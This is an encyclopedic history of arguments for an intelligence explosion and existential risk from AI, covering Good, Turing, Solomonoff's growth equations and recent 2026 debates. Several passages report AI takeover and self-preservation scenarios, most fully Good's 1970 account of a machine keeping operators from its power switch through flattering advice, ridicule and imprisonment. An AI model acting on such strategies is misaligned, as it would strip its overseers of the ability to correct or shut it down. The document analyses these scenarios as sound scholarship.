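# Origins of the arguments for an intelligence explosion and existential risk from AI

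## The argument and the words used to state it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence, caused by machines designing better machines, which then design still better ones. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. Many who have taken it up since expect the process to end in superintelligence, a system much better than the best humans in practically every intellectual field, and some fear that such a system would destroy humanity. For most of the idea's history nobody had a machine on which to test it, but that has begun to change. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue from preliminary evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that an explosion is possible. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and people from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build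 the most advanced systems. But *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes researchers as divided over whether an explosion can happen at all.

### The argument in seven steps

Authors cut the argument up differently. The philosopher David Chalmers gave it three premises: there will be AI of human level, AI above human level will follow soon after, and AI far above human level soon after that. This is the version in Chalmers (2010), *The Singularity*. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on catastrophic risk from AI, also condense the argument to three lines, but theirs open with a superintelligent system already able to dominate the world and close with a catastrophe. Chalmers's premises stop roughly where theirs begin. Spelled out in full, the chain has seven steps:

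1. Designing AI systems is an intellectual task.
2. A machine could come to do that task as well as people do.
3. Its owners could copy such a machine many times over and run the copies fast.
4. Each improvement would make the next one easier or larger.
5. The resulting system would be far more capable than humanity.
6. Its goals need not be ours.
7. The outcome could therefore be a catastrophe that nobody could undo.

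Step 1 is that a machine that excels at every intellectual task also excels at making machines. This is close to a truism, but the loop depends on it.

To support step 2, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, that engineers will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave intelligently. John Searle and other philosophers had objected that a simulated brain might understand nothing. Chalmers avoided this objection by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, since a machine with superhuman output would transform the world whatever went on inside it. By 2026, step 2 could be partly tested by observation. Chan and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that AI systems, with only broad human supervision, carried out 1% of the company's research and development in March 2026 and 26% by August. These figures are the company's own, and Chan and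 colleagues add that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

A machine researcher is so different from a human one because it can be copied, as in step 3. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level, if running costs are similar to today's, a single leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

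Most of the disagreement over speed concerns step 4 and depends on the returns on research, meaning how much further improvement a given amount of research effort yields as a technology advances. If every advance uses up some of the easy ideas, a fast-growing workforce of machines might only keep progress steady. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine, his name for a superintelligence. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argue that it may not, either because ideas get harder to find or because the loop runs short of an input such as human labour, computing power for experiments or data. Chan and colleagues acknowledge these obstacles and add that training a new system can take three months or more, which a more capable designer would not obviously shorten.

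Step 5 assumes that one system can have more intelligence than another, and Chalmers admits that without such a comparison "greater than human" has no meaning. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, complains that two of the best-known writers on the subject, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, seem to treat intelligence as a single dimension, and that neither discusses the concept at length in his book. This matters in practice because a system could far surpass people at mathematics and at breaking into computers while staying ordinary at other tasks, and Chan and colleagues accept that this would give society more time.

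Step 6 moves the argument from what a machine could do to what it would do. Müller points out that inferring risk from superintelligence requires a separate premise, that great intelligence does not bring benevolence. Kantian ethics holds something like the opposite, that a better reasoner understands morality better. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives two reasons for worry: people find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a machine, and a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, since it cannot reach the goal once it is switched off.

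Ben Garfinkel has criticised a common argument for this step, that most possible goals would be dangerous. Most possible designs for an aeroplane have at least one window open, he points out, but aeroplanes fly with their windows shut because designers have good reason to shut them. Burden and colleagues, who report the example, reply that alignment (making an AI system pursue what its designers or humanity intend) is proving harder than making systems more capable, and that a slight error in a powerful enough system could be fatal. Garfinkel's point survives this reply, because the danger depends on how well designers can control the goals of the systems they build, and counting possible goals gives little evidence of that.

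For the last step, Andrew Critch and David Krueger supply what they call the human fragility argument in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). Human survival depends on many physical, chemical and biological conditions, and most possible states of the Earth would kill everyone. If a system powerful enough to remake the planet were released without any effort at safety, it would therefore probably leave the planet in one of those states, even without malice. Critch and Krueger grant that, without a rigorous theory of human safety, it is hard to tell how much danger a particular system poses or how much of that danger safety work would remove.

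### The terms

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "singularity" for the end state, "intelligence explosion" for the process that leads there, and "recursive self-improvement" for the mechanism that drives that process. General usage is much less tidy.

*Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which an AI system's own work makes it or its successors better at that same work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, popularised the phrase from 2001 onwards and may have coined it. The word "self" misleads people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that no single program has to rewrite its own code, since the loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and the computers they share. Authors also differ on how much of the work the AI must do. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord includes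 cases in which humans still do almost everything and cases in which the gains soon taper off. Favaro and Clark (2026) reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. The process is already under way by Ord's definition but not by Favaro and Clark's, so a report that it has begun tells readers little unless they know which definition it uses.

The term *intelligence explosion* also has several meanings. Chan and colleagues use it for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it for capabilities becoming infinite in finite time. A tenfold speed-up that lasted two years and then stopped would meet only the looser definition. Ord's mathematics contains such infinities, but he doubts that anyone in the field expects a real one; they mark the point where a model must stop matching reality. The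 term is ordinarily used in Good's sense, a rapid rise in intelligence because machines design better machines, which does not require infinite growth.

The *singularity* is the point beyond which technological change driven by superhuman intelligence is said to become unpredictable to humans. Chalmers found that people used the word for three things: ever-faster change with unpredictable results, Good's intelligence explosion, and a literal divergence of speed and intelligence to infinity. He proposed a standard for *superintelligence*, a system at least as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse.

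An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second part of the definition includes a future in which people survive but have no say over what happens to them. Burden and colleagues point out that an AI system is always *aligned* with somebody, whether a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. A system aligned with its owner could still harm everyone else.

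### Speed without danger, danger without speed

Steps 1 to 5 concern speed and power, while steps 6 and 7 concern danger. A person can accept either half and reject the other, and people have defended all four combinations.

Chan and colleagues include many hedges, but they think the feedback loop could overcome the frictions against it, and the possible results they list include a loss of control that, at the extreme, ends in human extinction.

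Kurzweil agrees that the change will be fast but sees little of the danger. He predicted the singularity for 2045, and Burden and colleagues describe him as far more optimistic than his contemporaries about humanity's ability to control what it builds. He bases his prediction of superintelligence largely on extrapolating the growth of computing power, so he shares Good's conclusion more than his argument.

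Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described in 2019 how the danger could arise without a sudden leap. In one of his scenarios, companies and governments hand more and more work to AI systems trained on measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as fewer reported crimes in place of less crime. As the systems gradually improve, their goals gain influence over the future, and people lose most of their control without any single moment of takeover. Christiano's view has since shifted. In September 2026 Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quoted him on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The mathematician Norbert Wiener had much earlier given a warning that didn't depend on a sudden leap. According to *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of risks from AI, Wiener was warning by 1960 that the purpose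 people put into a machine might differ from what they really wanted, and Good later added the threat of rapid self-improvement.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) rejects the arguments for both an intelligence explosion and existential risk. It treats the explosion as the foundation of the whole case for existential risk, and objects that sixty years have brought no empirical confirmation, since no AI design has shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement. That was hard to dispute in December 2025, and the growing use of AI in research since then does not by itself refute it. But ruling out an explosion would not rule out existential risk, because Christiano's gradual scenario never relied on one and a critic has to answer it separately.

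### Reasoning ahead of the evidence

The seven steps came from long-horizon analysis, which uses general principles and long trends, rather than tests of existing systems, to reason about outcomes decades or more ahead. Alan Turing, doing this kind of work in 1950, conceded that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views on thinking machines, but he defended conjecture because it suggests useful lines of research.

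To make the argument easier to check, Chalmers wrote out its premises, so that an opponent has to choose one to deny and accept the consequences of denying it. This exposes gaps in the reasoning, though it cannot show that the premises are true. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but the missed date does little to refute his argument, because none of its steps contains a date. The absence of dates makes long-horizon analysis durable but also difficult to refute.

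A forecast tested on existing systems is easier to prove wrong. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would begin to accelerate without more human labour or training compute if each one-unit gain in model capabilities, measured on an index that combines many tests, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They use speed-ups reported by AI engineers to put the actual increase at about 9% since the first coding agents appeared, and rising, an estimate they call rough. They have stated the threshold in advance, so a later measurement above 15% would reverse the conclusion that this acceleration has not yet begun.

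Measurements can also change opinion quickly. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, according to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee. Several forecasters promptly revised their dates, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought they should have done some months earlier. But Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR considered most useful, as Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and sceptics quoted in *Iron Makes Iron* note that the company's spending on computing power has grown even faster. Even if the measurement were flawless, a forecaster would still have to reason from general principles to get from a doubled pace on well-specified tasks to a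 system that surpasses humanity.

### Broad questions and narrow work

A broad strategic question is one about AI as a whole whose answer would change what many people should work on. One example is whether AI will advance gradually or in a sudden jump. AI Impacts, a research group that studied past technologies, found that sudden jumps were rare. If AI follows the usual pattern, engineers will have time to watch moderately capable systems misbehave and to correct the next design. After a sudden jump, they might not get a second try. Another example is which dangers matter most. Burden and colleagues cite a survey in which prominent safety and governance researchers disagreed considerably about the most likely route to disaster, and most were unsure of their own estimates. Someone who fears that AI will destabilize nuclear deterrence has reason to choose quite different work from someone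 who fears machines with the wrong goals.

Narrow concrete work is research on a well-defined problem where experiment or proof can check progress. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Jan Leike and colleagues built simple simulated environments that each test for one fault, such as causing damage on the way to a goal or exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The leading algorithms of the time did badly. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, is also concrete. Chris Olah and colleagues traced the connections between artificial neurons and found groups that detect curves or the heads of dogs, and anyone with the network can look for the same groups. Whether such findings help people control a superintelligence is a broad question that experiments on that network will not answer.

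### Three periods

Burden and colleagues divide the history into three periods. The first, lasting until about 2000, was one of speculation, when a few people made large claims without a formal framework or observations to support them. In the second, a period of formal reasoning, researchers treated an AI system as a rational agent that maximises expected value and used decision theory to work out what such an agent would do. Dedicated institutes and online communities appeared in the same years. The third, a period of empirical research, began shortly after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, when advances in neural networks gave researchers systems to experiment on and attracted funding and recruits.

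The periods overlap. Ord points out that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff was already modelling the intelligence explosion with differential equations in 1985, well within the supposedly speculative period, and Burden and colleagues themselves describe a mathematical programme that continued into the empirical period. Their dates are best read as marking when a new kind of evidence became common. They wrote in 2023, when empirical work mostly meant studying toy environments and the internal workings of neural networks. By 2026, economists and outside evaluators were trying to measure the feedback loop itself.

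## I. J. Good and the first statement of the intelligence explosion

Three writers before Good had each stated part of the argument. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about machines as a danger to humanity, collects the relevant passages.

### Butler, von Neumann and Turing

The English novelist Samuel Butler argued in 1863 that people were building their own successors. He wrote that machines were becoming more powerful and better at regulating themselves every day, and would eventually hold "the real supremacy over the world". He recommended destroying all of them. But in Butler's account people make the improvements, so machines advance only as fast as human engineers can work, and he expected them to take ages to gain supremacy.

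The mathematician John von Neumann came closer in lectures of 1948 and 1949 on automata, by which he meant machines that can build other machines. He argued that an automaton below a certain level of complexity can only build something simpler than itself, while one above that level can build something equally complex or more so. In the 1949 version, the process could become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex than itself. This is very nearly Good's loop, but it concerns complexity, and a more complex machine need not be more intelligent. Von Neumann also doesn't discuss what would happen to people in the passages that Muehlhauser quotes.

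In 1951, Alan Turing said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect the machines to take control. He was thinking of machines that learn, but did not discuss a machine that designs its own successor, the step that makes an intelligence explosion self-reinforcing.

During the Second World War, Good was Turing's chief statistician at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where they talked about intelligent machines and played chess. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, the filmmaker James Barrat traces the idea of an intelligence explosion indirectly to those conversations and also to Good's later reading on neural networks.

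### The lecture at IBM

Good dated the idea to a book review he wrote in 1951, and a commenter on Muehlhauser's timeline found a hint of it there. He set out the loop in a lecture at IBM's research laboratory in December 1958, which IBM printed the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He therefore had the idea at least three years before 1962, which is roughly when Barrat says it came to him, after he had evaluated some neural network research for IBM.

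Most of the lecture is about the perceptron, a simple artificial neural network devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Good was not very impressed, and the first of Rosenblatt's main contributions he listed was choosing a good name. He discussed the explosion only in two short paragraphs at the end. Once somebody had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, he said, its owners could have it design a better one. An "explosion" would then clearly occur, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer have to work. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that it would be important to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

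So the first full statement of the intelligence explosion already included extinction as a possible result. Good proposed getting the machines' goals right as a remedy, but did not say how to do it.

In his less famous last paragraph, Good wrote that he thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it came near a "critical size", a phrase von Neumann had used, though Good cited nobody for it. If so, the world would go very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many excellent ones. He concluded that programming ordinary computers to imitate intelligence was especially important work, because its partial successes would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. His argument depends on there being a critical size, for which he offered no evidence.

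Good thought it was "odds on" that people would build a really useful artificial brain within the next hundred years. If they did, he estimated it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or roughly 13 to 30 years.

### The essay of 1962

Good returned to the subject in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), a short chapter in a collection of scientific speculations that he edited, and described the route to the explosion in stages. He thought the hard part would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and for a small percentage more they could match the baby Newton. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it for a larger and more economical design.

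An "explosive development in science" would follow. In an endnote, Good defined "explosive" as far faster than anything before in any science, so even a burst of progress that later levelled off would count.

Most of the essay concerns the consequences. Machines would cure diseases and so cause overpopulation, and the efficient robots they designed would put people out of work. Good expected the machines to make political and economic suggestions to compensate for these problems. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He was not much worried about the Cold War, though. If the first two machines were American and Russian, they would presumably meet at a summit conference and decide to merge. He added "Oracles of the world unite!", and it is hard to know how seriously he meant any of this. He guessed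 the date would be 1978.

Good considered the possibility that a selfish machine might decline to design its own replacement. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger, so that its selfishness would no longer be an obstacle. This would allow the intelligence explosion to continue, but it would also make a selfish machine much more capable, which Good did not comment on.

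### The paper of 1965

Good based the widely quoted *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) on talks from 1962 and 1963. The paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine."

Good never quite argued for his opening claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine. He came closest when he estimated what such a machine would be worth. The economist C. F. Carter had valued John Maynard Keynes's contribution to the world at no less than £100,000 million. Good proposed a value a million times as large for the machine, a "megakeynes", because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. Barrat interprets the opening sentence in the context of the nuclear arms race and Good's experience of the war, in which computing machines had helped defeat a mortal enemy. Good himself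 later said that these had been his words "during the Cold War". But survival depends on the machine only if the other dangers are grave, people cannot handle them unaided, and the machine does not turn out to be a worse danger. Good had doubts about the last condition. He wrote that the machine would be worth a megakeynes, "although the sign is uncertain", and mentioned that the human race might become redundant.

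Most of the paper is about the brain. Good believed that designers of the first ultraintelligent machine would have to understand human thought better, and he offered a theory to help them. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a thought corresponds to a cell assembly, a large set of neurons that briefly keep one another active. Hebb's student P. M. Milner pointed out that neurons must also inhibit one another, because otherwise the assemblies would spread over the whole cortex. Good accepted both points and thought that an assembly lasts up to about half a second. He added subassemblies, smaller and more tightly connected groups of neurons within an assembly. In his theory, when an assembly breaks up, its subassemblies stay active for a while, typically about ten seconds, and help determine which assembly fires next.

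Good's best illustration is A. C. Aitken, who could recite several hundred digits of pi. Suppose that each digit from 0 to 9 has its own assembly. Aitken cannot identify the next digit just from knowing that the last was a 6, since many different digits follow a 6. But each assembly leaves behind subassemblies that fade at different rates, so the traces of a digit recited six steps ago differ from those of one recited just now. Together the traces record the last six digits in order. If no run of six digits occurs twice in the stretch he has memorised, that record is enough to identify the next digit, such as the 5 that follows 415926.

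Good applied the same idea to meaning, proposing that the meaning of a sentence lies in the subassemblies it leaves active. Storing meanings instead of wordings also saves a lot of space. If every proposition had a hundred wordings, a brain that stored wordings would need 10,000 links to connect two propositions, while a brain that stored meanings would need one. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would need to save space in the same way, and that a large enough neural network could learn to do so through rewards and punishments, much as a child does. Designers would therefore not have to solve every problem about meaning first.

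This was a large part of why he thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. His other reason was hardware. The cortex has about five billion neurons, but he expected electronic components to run perhaps a million times faster than neurons. He also thought money could make up for a lack of ingenuity, since a well-designed machine might need a billion components and a carelessly designed one might work with ten thousand times as many. And he expected that by about 1980 people and computers working closely together would achieve enough to attract large grants. This was not much of a forecast, because although he estimated the speed of the components fairly carefully, he guessed at how long it would take to learn how to arrange them. Good admitted that nobody knew which features of the cortex mattered for intelligence,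 and that without better theory the amount of experiment needed "might be prohibitive".

Good describes the intelligence explosion in a single paragraph near the start of the paper. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concludes that there would then unquestionably be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

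People who quote Good often omit that final condition. John Gray (2023), in *The human era is ending*, ends the quotation just before it, as does an online collection of Good's sayings. Barrat complained about the habit, but Good himself left the condition out when he repeated the claim about the last invention in his conclusions. Omitting it turns the sentence into a simple promise, whereas the full version depends on a machine that is already obedient explaining how to keep it obedient. A machine that was not docile would have no reason to explain this truthfully, or at all, so its owners would need some control over it before they could ask for more.

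### Does the explosion follow?

The step from "surpasses us at designing machines" to "could design a better machine than itself" is reasonably good. People would have designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer should be able to improve on their work, unless their design was already close to the best possible. One objection is that Good's definition compares the machine with any individual human, whereas whole industries design machines. Good could fairly have answered that machines could communicate fast enough to act as one, a point he made in his 1962 essay.

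Even if every machine designs a better one, as Good required, an explosion does not necessarily follow. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 units more intelligent than itself on some scale, the successor designs one 5 units better, the next gain is 2.5 units, and so on. The total gain never reaches 20 units. Or suppose each gain is the same size but each design takes twice as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the tenth takes 512 years. There is an explosion only if designing each successor gets easier instead of harder. For example, if the first design takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, any number of generations fits into two years.

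So the inference needs a further premise about how hard each improvement is compared with the ability that the previous one brought. Good didn't state such a premise in 1965, and the word "unquestionably" covers the place where it should be. (Chalmers later supplied one, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines.)

Some of what Good wrote bears on the missing premise. In 1965 he replied to B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it is easier to make people in the usual way. Good answered that if engineers could build such a machine, then "at double the cost" it could probably be ultraintelligent. His baby Newton, who costs only slightly more than an ordinary baby, makes a similar point. These remarks suggest that increasing a machine's intelligence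 is not especially hard around the human level. They are guesses, however, and even if they are right, they concern only how hard it is to reach the first ultraintelligent machine, not how hard further improvements would be. His claim that good design might save a factor of ten thousand in components is more relevant, since it implies that a clever designer would have plenty left to improve, but it was also a guess.

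Most of the objections to Good's argument had already appeared in his own essay of 1962. In an endnote, he wondered whether a brain beyond a certain size would run into insuperable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries can. He thought other factors, such as the weight of the head, better explained why human brains have stayed as small as they are. He also discussed a possible ceiling on machine intelligence, which would leave machines useful mainly for finding information, translating, and writing uninspired poetry at great speed. He regarded it as "odds on" that no ceiling existed. An associate editor of the collection added a note in square brackets, objecting that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. If improving intelligence is such a problem, progress would be too slow for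 an explosion. In 1962, Good treated the matter as a bet with favourable odds, which is about as much as his reasons could support. By 1965 he had dropped these doubts from his argument without answering any of them.

Good's loop starts with a machine that already far surpasses everyone, so human intelligence is "left far behind" before the first improvement takes place. If anyone builds such a machine, most of his hopes and fears about it apply whether or not it goes on to design a better one. The missing premise determines how far and how fast machine intelligence advances after that. It matters much more in versions of the argument that start with a machine of merely human ability, because in those versions machines surpass humans only through the loop.

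### Switching off the power

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, and he wrote more about its dangers than he had before. He explained why the obvious safeguard, keeping control of the power switch, would not be enough. Muehlhauser reprints the passage.

The machine could keep anyone willing to use the switch away from it. It could begin by recommending that its operators be well paid and that they be older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have people who objected ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", after the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machinery in the nineteenth century. If ridicule failed, it could have them imprisoned or executed.

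This scenario is persuasive because its early steps require neither force nor secrecy. Each is a piece of sensible-sounding advice, and people would already be taking the machine's advice on everything else. In 1962 Good had looked forward to machines making political suggestions, in boxes impressive enough to command respect. By 1970 he had seen that a trusted adviser is well placed to take over. The scenario assumes that the machine wants to stay on and that nobody notices the pattern in its recommendations. Good concluded that people should keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", if possible, "just as we should with politicians". He had proposed the same remedy in 1959, and he still had no method for carrying it out.

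Good also considered how bad the worst case would be. If machines that were not conscious replaced people, their society might carry on in complicated ways with nobody there to be interested in it. He gave such a "zombie world" a value of zero and thought it preferable to the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery, which he valued below zero.

In the same paper, Good argued that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, the consequences would be so enormous, good or bad, that it was not too early to think about them. He called for an association to consider the matter and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. This argument is stronger than his predicted dates because it doesn't depend on a confident forecast. It gives a reason to discuss safeguards, but it doesn't identify which problems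 to work on.

In 1982 Good returned to the problem of giving a machine the right goals. Philosophers had failed to settle the basic questions of ethics in 2,500 years, so a designer who waited for them might wait forever. One approach "that cannot be ruled out", he wrote, was to build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems. This approach has the same difficulty as the docile machine of 1965. People can often check a mathematical proof they could not have found, but they have no comparable way to check an answer in ethics, so they would have to trust the machine's values before it had told them what good values are.

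### Why little followed

Muehlhauser's timeline, which ends in 1993, lists only five sources of new ideas in the more than twenty years after Good's 1970 paper. One is a novel and another is a remark Good made in 1982. The list is admittedly incomplete, and it leaves out anything that merely repeated an earlier point, so it understates how much people discussed the subject.

The general worry about intelligent computers was already public, so ignorance of it does not explain why the intelligence explosion was rarely discussed. *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (Burck, 1964) had already told *Fortune* readers about the fear that computers would become intelligent enough to push most people into a humiliatingly inferior role, and about the separate fear that people would hand over their important decisions. Good thought that his colleagues were missing a more specific point. He wrote in 1965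 that it was curious that the explosion came up so seldom outside science fiction. To show that highly intelligent people could overlook it, he used Bowden's remark, which pictured a machine that matched a human being but went no further. Good also expected some readers to find his remarks fanciful, and the idea's association with science fiction probably added to that impression.

A second reason is that the machines were so poor. Firschein (1973) examined the likely effects of the whole field of artificial intelligence on society, which is close to what Good had requested three years before. The study started from the accurate premise that machines were "still remote" from anything as complex as human thought, then considered hypothetical products and their applications. A competent study of social impact could miss the question of superintelligence this way, because reasoning from prospective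 products does not lead as far as an ultraintelligent machine. Good's argument for starting early was meant to hold even if the machine was a long way off, but acting on it meant taking time away from problems people could already see.

Nobody seems to have refuted Good. When a commenter complained that Muehlhauser had left out the sceptics, Muehlhauser asked for any criticism of the idea from before 1993, and the discussion produced none, though the associate editor's bracketed note of 1962 arguably counts as one. The commenter's explanation was that people don't bother to criticise an idea until it becomes popular. The lack of criticism is therefore weak evidence about whether Good's contemporaries would have accepted the argument if they had examined it.

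Where Good published may also have played a part. His 1959 warning came at the end of an IBM report on perceptrons, his 1965 argument took up one paragraph of a long paper on the brain, and his 1970 call for an association appeared in a journal of environmental studies. The novelist Vernor Vinge quoted the 1965 definition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), and by the time of Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), researchers were citing all three texts together as the beginning of their subject.

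### "Survival" and "extinction"

Good moved to Virginia Tech in 1967 and died in 2009. Barrat later went there to learn about him from his friends, including Leslie Pendleton, who had become Good's assistant in 1980 and looked after his papers. She recalled that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, and she gave Barrat a copy of a short autobiography he had written in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. Nobody had read it out at the ceremony, and Barrat thinks Pendleton was probably the only person who knew it existed.

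Good wrote the note in the third person. He quoted the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and said that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He believed that international competition meant people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings."

The evidence for this is a single document made public by one writer, although Pendleton had remembered the change of mind before she looked for the paper. The note is also very short. Gray explains that Good had come to believe machines would rewrite their own programming and weaken or outwit any rule requiring them to be friendly. Perhaps he had, but the only cause mentioned in the published extract is competition between countries.

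Barrat, who had previously grouped Good with optimists like Kurzweil, calls the note a U-turn. But Good had already named extermination as a possible outcome in his first full statement of the idea, and in 1970 he had described in some detail how a machine might escape control. His view of rivalry between nations changed more. In 1962 he had supposed that an American machine and a Russian one would settle their countries' quarrel by joining together, but by 1998 he thought such rivalry would keep anyone from stopping in time.

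## Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge put dates on the explosion

Good guessed at dates, but he never calculated how fast progress would go once machines were contributing to it. Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who worked on the mathematics of learning from data, made such a calculation in 1985, using a model that anyone can check. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, used a trend in hardware and an analogy with evolution to forecast a date that became much better known.

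### Solomonoff's milestones

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, described seven milestones and estimated the gaps between them.

| Milestone | What it means | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Modern AI research begins, at a summer meeting at Dartmouth College | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, much more likely 2 to 25 |
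| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it has read | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | A machine near human level at solving problems in fields such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D |
| F | Machines with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E |
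| G | Machines with many times that capacity | About 2036, from his growth model and hardware costs |

Solomonoff regarded B as the main bottleneck because too few people were working on general theory, and the commercial success of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge, was drawing bright students away from it. He had almost no progress on C to extrapolate from. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, an early attempt at a general theory of AI, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had succeeded in several fields but could not devise good rules of thumb for itself. If "a few years" means three to five, Solomonoff's likelier dates for B imply that milestone E, a human-level machine, would arrive between about 1995 and 2025.

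After that, reaching F is mostly a manufacturing problem. Solomonoff thought that at most several thousand people were responsible for advances in computer science, so ten thousand copies of the machine would roughly match them. Training the first one would cost a great deal, but its owners could then cheaply copy its memory to the others.

### The growth model

Let *c* be the size of the research community, counting people and machines together, with *c* = 1 at the start. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let *R* be a fixed yearly budget for machine researchers. If *R* = 1, a year's budget at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff wrote two equations:

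d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

In the equation for *c*, the community grows each year by as much machine capacity as the budget can buy. In the equation for *x*, the cost of computing falls at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone halved this cost every four years, so *A* is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

To combine them, rewrite the equation for *x* as d*x*/d*t* = *Acx*. Since *x* is (d*c*/d*t*)/*R*, this becomes d*x*/d*t* = (*A*/*R*) *c* d*c*/d*t*. Integrating from the starting values gives *x* = 1 + (*A*/2*R*)(*c*² − 1), and putting that back into the equation for *c* gives

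d*c*/d*t* = *R* + (*A*/2)(*c*² − 1)

The square makes the growth explosive. Once *c* is large, a community twice the size grows four times as fast, so its next doubling takes half as long. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite period. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so it never reaches infinity.

Solomonoff calculated that infinity would arrive after 4.62 years if *R* is 1, 11.11 years if it is 0.1, and 21.51 years if it is 0.01. (An exact calculation gives times about a tenth of a year shorter.) Cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from cheaper computing.

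To turn this into a date, he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand brains' worth would have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall by a factor of about a thousand, to $100 million, by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would buy a tenth of a research community annually at the 2025 price, so *R* is 0.1. In the exact solution, the community doubles after 5.3 years and reaches ten times its original size just before year ten. It passes a hundred times its original size after 10.9 years and becomes infinite about six weeks later, in 2036.

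### What produces the infinity

Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity, writing that infinities in science usually show that the equations are no longer valid. He claimed only a factor of at least 100, which he counted as milestone G.

The explosion depends on the assumption that more researchers make computing improve proportionally faster. If computing costs instead kept halving every four years however many machines joined, the same budget would make the community only about 4.3 times its original size after eleven years. It would then grow exponentially, which is fast but not an explosion.

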